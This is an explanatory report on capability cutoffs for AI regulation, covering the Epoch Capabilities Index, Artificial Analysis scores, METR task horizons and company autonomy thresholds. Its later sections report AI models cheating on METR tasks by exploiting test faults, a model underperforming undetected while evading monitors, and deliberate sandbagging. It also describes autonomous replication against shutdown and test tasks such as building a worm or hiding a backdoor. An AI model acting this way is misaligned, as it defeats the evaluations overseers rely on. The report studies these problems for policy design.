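Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test, to zero. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 2.65, which is 46 percent higher. Epoch AI's published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which is 15 percent higher. Both scales have an arbitrary zero, so neither percentage is meaningful, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

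One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. For a model whose ECI score is near a benchmark's difficulty level, one more point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is about 26 days of progress at the frontier. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's task horizon.

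A cutoff of 150 thus means "about as capable as GPT-5 on these tests", and someone has to show separately that a duty should start there. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. This is a serious problem for anyone forecasting progress, but it matters less for a cutoff, which only requires knowing which side of a line a model is on.

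It can be hard to establish whether a model has passed a cutoff on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1, with a 90 percent interval from 158.7 to 164.4, which is as wide as five months of progress. Policymakers who set a cutoff of 160 would have to decide whether to apply it to the central value, the bottom of the interval (fewer false alarms) or the top (fewer misses). Scores also change when new results come in, because Epoch AI re-estimates them all together. Smol AI gave Claude Opus 5 an ECI of 159 at its launch in July 2026, and Epoch AI's September table has it at 161.6, so the model would have crossed a cutoff of 160 without changing.

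A single score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. It now publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which would suit an action threshold better than the single ECI.

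The choice of tests also affects the result. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gets different values because it uses more benchmarks, drops eight that people find easy and scores each reasoning setting separately. It also adds human results, which give the scale a reference point outside AI. Anthropic's version of ECI includes internal tests, so its values also differ from the public ones.

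### A cutoff on the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler method, a weighted average. This works because the company runs the tests itself and so has few missing scores. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). People chose these weights, whereas ECI estimates from the data how informative each test is. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, counts for 15 percent, so a model that gains 20 percentage points on it gains 3 points on the index.

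In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave Anthropic's model a score of 65. The company's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* gave Meta's Muse Ember 36, and Muse Wonder scored 44. A cutoff of 40 flags Claude Fable 5.2 and Muse Wonder, while a cutoff of 50 or 60 flags only Claude Fable 5.2. The choice between 50 and 60 would matter for a model that scored 55. Muse Ember falls below all three cutoffs, but it costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. The index doesn't account for the fact that a user could have Muse Ember try a task about fifty times for the price of one attempt by Muse Wonder.

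Adding an older model to the comparison creates a larger problem. On September 2, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) gave another Meta model a score of 62 at its maximum setting. The same model at the same setting scores 37 on the current index, according to Artificial Analysis.

| Model and version of the index | Score | Cutoff of 40 | Cutoff of 50 | Cutoff of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
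| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 65 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Muse Wonder, November | 44 | flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| Muse Ember, November | 36 | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| Muse Spark 1.3, September | 62 | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Muse Spark 1.3, November | 37 | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |

Muse Spark 1.3 fell from above every cutoff to below all of them because Artificial Analysis had replaced tests in its index. The model's largest gain in September came on τ³-Bench Banking, which was added only in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and is not among the nine tests in the November version. The first Muse Spark had a similar history, scoring 52 at its launch in April and 43 in a comparison that Artificial Analysis published in August. Artificial Analysis now estimates its score at 31.

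Making the tests harder helps an index compare current models because it keeps the leaders' scores apart, but it would be a serious fault in an index used in a law. A cutoff of 50 written into a rule in September would have become much more lenient by November without lawmakers deciding to change it. The rule could name a fixed version of the index, but that version would saturate. ECI offers a compromise because it can add new tests while keeping the values of its two anchor models fixed. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes this as Epoch AI's rough plan, though Epoch AI has not ruled out revisiting those anchors.

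### Position relative to the best models

A relative definition avoids fixed numbers. The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it is better than all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues also count weaker models if they trail the state of the art by at most a year. If progress is steady, the two rules set nearly the same threshold, which is the level of the best model from a year ago.

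Epoch AI's table shows how such a line moves, if a model's release date counts as the start of wide deployment. On August 6, 2026, the best model that had been out for a year was OpenAI's o3-pro, with an ECI of 147.5. The next day GPT-5 had been out for a year, and the Forum's line rose to 150. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released that April with an ECI of 149.2, therefore stopped being a frontier model on August 7 without any action by its developer.

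Under the rule from Brundage and colleagues, whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro was covered that August depends on what "a year behind" means. If it means 14 ECI points below Claude Fable 5's 162.5, the threshold was 148.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was still covered. The gap between the two thresholds is smaller than the uncertainty in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score, so it can't be classified with confidence under either rule.

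The rules differ more when progress stops or companies hold models back. If no better model appeared for over a year, the Forum's definition would cover at most the single best model, because nothing else would beat the old leaders. Brundage and colleagues' rule would still cover every model that kept up with those leaders. The Forum also compares models only with widely deployed ones, so its comparison leaves out systems such as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not release to the public. The "state of the art" in Brundage and colleagues' rule could include such systems, but outsiders have no way to test them.

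A threshold set relative to the frontier never needs revising, which suits a duty that depends on limited staff. Brundage and colleagues use their definition to allocate audits, with a basic level for frontier AI in general and a more thorough one for the companies closest to the state of the art.

But a relative line, like a compute cutoff that rises with the frontier, stops covering models that are still as dangerous as before. By November 18, 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had been out for a year, and its ECI of 153.1 had become the Forum's line. GPT-5, at 150, fell below it, although OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High in biology and the model had not changed. A new model at GPT-5's level from a developer with no safety record would not have been covered either. A relative definition can therefore be used to decide who gets the most scrutiny, but safeguards for a particular danger need a fixed cutoff.

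### Scores that are too high

Every kind of cutoff described here depends on scores that reflect real ability. A common problem is contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or answers during training and can recall them without being able to solve similar problems. Benchmarks that reuse old material are especially vulnerable, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that 38 percent of the benchmarks it reviewed reuse existing tests or exams.

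In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a test, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so nobody could tell whether a pass mark was too high or too low. Ho and colleagues had already found that SWE-bench Verified scores predicted METR's task horizons less accurately than guessing the average every time.

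Keeping the questions secret helps, though outsiders then have to trust that the questions are sound. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 tasks for one of its nine tests. But secrecy doesn't stop a developer from training heavily on tasks that resemble the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more than others. If so, the real gap between open and closed models is wider than the four months Epoch AI reports.

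Developers can also publish only their favorable results. Epoch AI limits the effect on ECI by running its own tests and by taking scores from independent leaderboards, which include both good and bad results. Some models cheat during the test, as has happened on METR's tasks. All of these practices make a model look more capable than it is, so in a safety rule they mostly cause false alarms.

### Scores that are too low

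Scores that are too low are the greater danger for a safety rule, because the rule then misses models it should cover. Developers now want high scores because customers compare them, but developers near a cutoff would want low ones if a law attached costly duties to the score, as EU law can through its benchmark criterion. A developer could sandbag (deliberately lower its score), for example by testing its model with poor tools or little time to reason.

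By ECI's formula, a model's score would fall from 151 to 150 if it lost about four percentage points on ARC-AGI, two on WeirdML and similarly small amounts on other benchmarks. The six-point spread on GPQA Diamond from software settings alone is larger than these losses. A regulator who saw only the final score couldn't distinguish deliberate failure from ordinary noise.

Underperformance is harder to catch when a model can tell a test from real use, because it can behave differently in each. Even an honest developer may then get a misleading result. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when pushed to evade monitors, which suggests that watching the model during the test is not enough. A tester can also compare the score with the model's results on related tasks, or train the model further on the tested skill and see whether its score jumps. Both checks require more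 access to the model than operators of public leaderboards have.

Some low scores reflect a real lack of skill. Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Unlike a sandbagging model, a model that never learned a skill has no hidden ability to use later. A rule that rewards lower scores should reward this kind of change to training data.

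But the reduction was modest. The model's predecessor scored 33 percent on the same test. Each percentage point represents more ability near the top of a test, so on a scale like ECI's, the removal undid about a quarter of the gain since that predecessor. A threshold of 80 percent would still have covered the new model, but one of 85 percent would not. The model's score on a general index would barely have changed. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on another of Artificial Analysis' indices on December 3. Moonshot made the model's weights public on November 4, so anyone with the missing material and enough computing power can now try to train the skill back in.

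## Task horizon: how human working time becomes a capability cutoff

Task horizon measures AI capability by the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. Time is a familiar unit, whereas a gain from 33 to 81 percent on a hacking test, or from 150 to 160 on the ECI, means little to anyone who doesn't know the test or the index. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and its chart of horizons by release date became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart also helped bring about calls to slow AI development, and they mention the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

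A policy could require stronger safeguards once a model can do tasks that take a person a day or a week. Anthropic's safety policy, for instance, has used software tasks of two to eight hours as a checkpoint. Along with the number of hours, a complete cutoff must specify the kind of task, the people whose hours count and the share of attempts that must succeed.

### From timed tasks to a success curve

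METR starts with a suite of tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. The easiest take a person a few minutes or less, and the hardest take more than a working day. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or failure.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI gets. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives a single slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and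 uses an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to find a scaffold that suits it. It then runs the model six times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may produce, and checks the runs for cheating.

The last step turns these successes and failures into a curve. For each model, METR fits the formula

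ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the time a person needs for a task and p is the model's chance of success on tasks of that length. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 1 correspond to a 50 percent chance and odds of 4 to an 80 percent chance. A higher α means a stronger model, and a higher β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. A computer finds the α and β that best match the results, with less weight on tasks from large families of similar ones.

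### From the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon

At a 50 percent chance of success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t₅₀) = α/β. At 80 percent the logarithm of the odds is ln 4, or about 1.386, so log₂(t₈₀) = (α − 1.386)/β. Subtracting one from the other gives

t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β)

The 80 percent horizon is therefore always shorter, and β determines by how much.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's corrected time horizons are about 12 hours at 50 percent success and about 70 minutes at 80 percent. The first is about 10.3 times the second, or 3.36 doublings, so β is 1.386/3.36, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. On this curve, its chance of success is 56 percent on an 8-hour task and 33 percent on a 40-hour one.

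METR first published a 50 percent horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 63 minutes for the model. On March 3, it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The corrected curve is steeper, which lowered the 50 percent horizon and raised the 80 percent one. A 13-hour cutoff at 50 percent would have covered the model in February but not in March.

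A cutoff of 8 hours at a 50 percent success rate covers Claude Opus 4.6 but not OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its chart on the same day with a horizon of about 6.5 hours. At an 80 percent success rate, the same cutoff covers neither model. A model whose success rate fell with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's does would need a 50 percent horizon of about 82 hours to reach 8 hours at 80 percent. A law that specified 8-hour tasks but not the success rate could therefore mean either of two cutoffs that differ by a factor of about ten.

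The right success rate depends on the danger. A hacker who can try again after every failure may need only 50 percent or much less, while a company that lets AI work unchecked needs far more than 80 percent. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 19 seconds, but that number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

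METR's formula gives each model its own slope. Nguyen and Fithian find that a single slope for all models better predicts results left out of the fit. If they are right, the ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons is the same for every model. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 would then make the cutoff harder for every model to reach without changing the order in which they reach it.

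The curve doesn't show how an agent's chance of failing changes during a task. If that chance were the same in every minute of human work, an agent's 80 percent horizon would be just under a third of its 50 percent horizon, or almost four hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate is only 70 minutes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts that the researcher Toby Ord proposed a constant failure rate in 2025 and later gave it up because agents seemed to fail less often the further they got into a task, but argues that the curve can't establish this either. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and if agents fail the hard ones early, the remaining attempts will look increasingly reliable even when no agent has become more reliable during a task.

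METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50 percent horizon averages over these differences, so a model below the cutoff may still complete some longer tasks every time. The cutoff would not catch that model even if one of those tasks were dangerous.

### What a cutoff in hours means in months

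Horizons have grown exponentially, so a cutoff in hours can be converted into a date. The delay from raising a cutoff is

delay = doubling time × log₂(new cutoff / old cutoff)

Raising the cutoff from 8 hours to 40 multiplies it by five, which is 2.32 doublings. The higher cutoff takes effect about 8 months after the lower one if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 16 months after it if they double every 7 months.

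| Cutoff raised from 8 hours to | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 1.0 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 4.3 | 16 months | 30 months |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |

Raising the required success rate can delay a cutoff more than raising the required task length. If success falls with task length as it does for Claude Opus 4.6, raising the required success rate on 8-hour tasks from 50 to 80 percent delays the cutoff by 3.36 doublings of the time horizon, or about one year at the faster doubling pace and two at the slower.

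Both doubling times come from METR, but they describe different periods. Horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR re-estimated the trend with its enlarged task suite, it found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, comes from its November 2026 update. The forecast delay before a cutoff roughly doubles or halves depending on how far back the forecaster measures the trend.

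Part of the early growth may also have been easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI and found that it barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so cutoffs of several hours are better supported. But a trend that starts in 2023 includes GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the later models whose horizons rose through the range where difficulty barely changes.

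The longest measured horizon rises in jumps because models are released one at a time, even though the trend looks smooth on a chart. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. By the end of February it was 12 hours. Any cutoff between 7 and 12 hours at 50 percent success would have taken effect with the same release, so choosing 8 hours or 10 would have made no difference to the date. A 13-hour cutoff would not have taken effect until the next major model.

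From 12 hours in February, the formula projects a 40-hour horizon in August 2026 at the faster pace and in February 2027 at the slower one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50 percent horizon, it fits the faster pace well, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

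Task horizons have grown faster than well-informed forecasters expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she raised her estimate to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). A legislature that relied on her first forecast to adopt a 24-hour cutoff in January would have expected to have most of a year to prepare. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6 onward, models would reach that cutoff around June.

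### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR's measurement is least certain for long tasks, which is the part that policies would use. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take a person 8 hours or more. METR had timed people on just 5 of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Long tasks are expensive to time because each attempt takes a professional at least a day and may fail.

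The intervals are wide because there are so few long tasks. Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range includes both 8 and 40 hours, so it's unclear whether the model passed either cutoff.

Changing the task suite also changes the results. METR's often-quoted figure for GPT-5, 2 hours and 17 minutes, comes from its first suite of 170 tasks. On the enlarged suite, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose to 3 hours and 34 minutes, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. A 3-hour cutoff would therefore have covered GPT-5 on the new suite but not on the old one. METR's switch to new test software also lowered the horizon of OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78 on identical tasks.

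METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires are new to each task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that the times may instead be too short, because METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. ErnestScribbler also calculates that if all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. That is 1.2 doublings, or about 4 months at the faster pace and 8 at the slower.

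The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that makes all tasks look longer shifts the whole trend without changing its slope. So the gap of about 8 months between an 8-hour and a 40-hour cutoff is better established than the date on which any model reaches either. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

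### The ceiling, and work that takes weeks

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" by the end of February 2026. Cotra reports that, of 19 software tasks that should take a person more than 8 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including 4 reliably. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data don't determine the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May, on the day it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If a law had set a 40-hour cutoff that month, nobody could have used the suite to check whether a model had reached it.

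Some models never get a published figure. In May, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without one, and it does not promise to cover every release. A policy that relied on METR's chart would need a rule for models that METR had not measured.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but it is less clear what a horizon of several weeks means. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so it would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task. Cotra points out that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't share the job of fixing one small bug, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project usually goes faster with a team, and almost nobody does a project of several years alone. She suspects that many such projects are bundles of tasks that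 take a few weeks each.

If so, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. A 2,000-hour cutoff would then add little to an 80-hour one. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can do without seeing the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and record-keeping than people would tolerate. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would give less weight to tasks that take a long time only because one person does them.

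### Other fields and messier work

Horizons in software don't carry over to other kinds of work. In follow-up studies, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A cutoff of 8 hours therefore has to be tied to a specific field. If a rule is about cyberattacks, the horizon should be measured on hacking tasks, because a model could have a long horizon in web development and a short one in breaking into networks, or the reverse.

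METR's agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of letting a program check it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than METR's trend suggests.

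These gaps cause false alarms in a policy meant to detect AI that can replace employees. They matter less for a policy against misuse, because success in some harmful work is easy to check, as it is in the tasks METR scores with programs. An attacker trying to break into a system, for example, can tell whether the attempt worked. Cotra adds that on some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours in early 2026, well above their measured values.

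### A model that cheated on the test

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

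| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval | Cutoff of 8 hours | Cutoff of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | flagged | not flagged |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | flagged | flagged |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | flagged | flagged |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes this as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model,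 and the top of the resulting interval is more than five working years.

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress even at the faster pace, and it comes from a decision about how to score a single model. METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. It also judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. Task horizon therefore contributed little to METR's verdict on an action threshold.

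METR's usual scoring would also create a bad incentive if a law relied on it. A model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon and is less likely to cross the cutoff, even though cheating doesn't make it safer. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so two honest testers could get different horizons from the same model. A policy could require testers to repeat a task with clearer instructions whenever a model cheats on it, or treat a high rate of cheating as a reason for closer scrutiny regardless of the model's horizon.

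METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The update of November 2026

METR had meanwhile been building harder tests. In September, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days with five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used conceptual arguments that people had rated. A small set of hard tasks can help experts judge one model, but it has too few different task lengths to fit a curve like the one for Time Horizon 1.1.

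On November 20, METR published new measurements on a larger scale. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. MIT Technology Review covered the update the same day. Newsroom America's summary of that coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones.

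Faisal reports that, on tasks whose answers a program can check, the best models' horizons still double about every 3.6 months and have reached about a working week. At that pace, they would reach four working weeks about seven months later. The new suite measures well beyond the old suite's limit of 16 hours, but most of its human times are estimates, so they are likely to be at least as uncertain as ErnestScribbler found the old suite's to be.

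Results were weaker where the work called for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR staff who graded the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another exercise, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have made some progress on designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

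A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer right away, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Such decisions are hard to test for the same reason. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tasks but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

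METR has too few judgment tasks to forecast how fast models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (quoted in Faisal). So for now, a policy can state a cutoff in hours for work that a program can check, but judgment tasks need people to grade the results against a standard, as METR's staff did.

Both kinds of evidence matter when the danger is AI taking over AI research. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR still thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

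## Autonomy: company thresholds written as a job the system can do unaided

METR judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, which is a judgment about a job rather than a number of hours. Several companies also use autonomy thresholds, which tie action to whether a system can do a particular job unaided.

Company policies have used two main autonomy thresholds. Autonomous replication means a model could copy itself to other computers, get money and computing power, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. Such a model could do harm where nobody controls it. Researcher replacement means a model could do the work of the people who build AI, which could produce new capabilities faster than its developer can test them.

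Companies have moved away from replication as a threshold. Anthropic made it a trigger in 2023 and downgraded it a year later. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists autonomy as a separate domain in the company's May 2024 policy, but the 2026 version has no such domain. Its closest equivalent is a level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control. OpenAI split up its old model autonomy category in April 2025. It now tracks self-improvement and treats replication as a research topic, because it thinks nobody yet understands well enough how replication would lead to severe harm. If one of its models became able to replicate, OpenAI plans to start tracking that capability.

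### The wording at three companies

The table compares thresholds for AI research from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the Anthropic policy that applied until February 2026.

| Threshold | What the system must do | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the same effect as "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" in 2024 | Meet OpenAI's High standard of security |
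| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown by "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a fivefold speed-up lasting several months | Halt further development until it has specified Critical safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Have already made AI progress "substantially" faster than in the past | Review safety before release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 recommended |
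| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | "Fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same review; security level 4 recommended |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 | "Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | Meet its ASL-3 security standard and explain in writing how it has reduced the risk from misaligned models |

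OpenAI's High level is probably the easiest to reach, because an assistant can be very useful and still need supervision. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November 2026. A system that could replace one entry-level researcher but not a team would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's automation level. Google DeepMind's condition on cost delays that level further, since a system that did a team's work at ten times the price would not count. "Any team" could mean either that automating one team is enough or that the system must be able to automate whichever team someone picks.

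Google DeepMind's acceleration level takes effect only after AI progress has sped up, so it can't give advance warning. But the company also sets "alert thresholds" below its main levels to prompt an earlier review.

The duties differ as much as the thresholds. OpenAI requires only better security for a model at High in self-improvement, but it also requires safeguards against misuse and misaligned models for one at High in cybersecurity. At Critical, the company has to stop, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet specified what would let it continue.

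Google DeepMind lets development continue above both of its levels. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for example if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. It argues that security level 4 will protect society only if the whole industry adopts it.

### Anthropic's replication test

Anthropic's first policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), had a much more precise threshold. Anthropic planned to test for early signs of replication, using tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. The policy listed five placeholder tasks, including building a simple worm that would carry a language model to poorly protected machines, hiding a backdoor in an open model, and doing an ordinary programming job.

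A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with a budget of roughly $1,000 a try. It crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which meant three of the five. The test was deliberately lenient. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each try would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing a task. Anthropic reasoned that a developer could probably raise a 10 percent success rate a good deal with a little more work.

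A model that crossed the threshold required ASL-3 safeguards, which include enough security to make it unlikely that non-state hackers could steal the model. If the required security was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training while it analyzed the risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* objected that a pass rate like this is hard to translate into a level of risk to society.

### When to test again

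Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to run these tests. It would test a model after every fourfold rise, and also every three months. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

Suppose the danger starts at 600 units of effective compute and a model fails the safety check from 100 units upward. A model tested at 99 units would pass. The next test would come at 396 units, still well short of 600, so training could continue while the testers worked.

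Anthropic's 2024 revision defined the measure more closely. Effective compute has risen by a factor of K if a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks as much as it would have from K times the training compute. Anthropic estimated that the compute used for frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms had added another factor of 2.8. Together that is about 11.8-fold a year, so a fourfold rise takes

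ln 4 / ln 11.8 ≈ 0.56 years, or just under seven months.

This calculation leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic had no good way to convert those into effective compute, so it used elapsed time to account for them. The growth of reinforcement learning since then has made this time-based rule more important.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a web page that records each revision, lists where the company fell short of the 2023 rules. The company finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced the placeholder tasks without amending the policy, though one reading of the policy required an amendment. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to show the sixfold margin, and it said its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

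The 2024 revision dropped the sixfold margin and extended the interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* adds that testing just before a release delays the release, which tempts companies to rush.

### From replication to research

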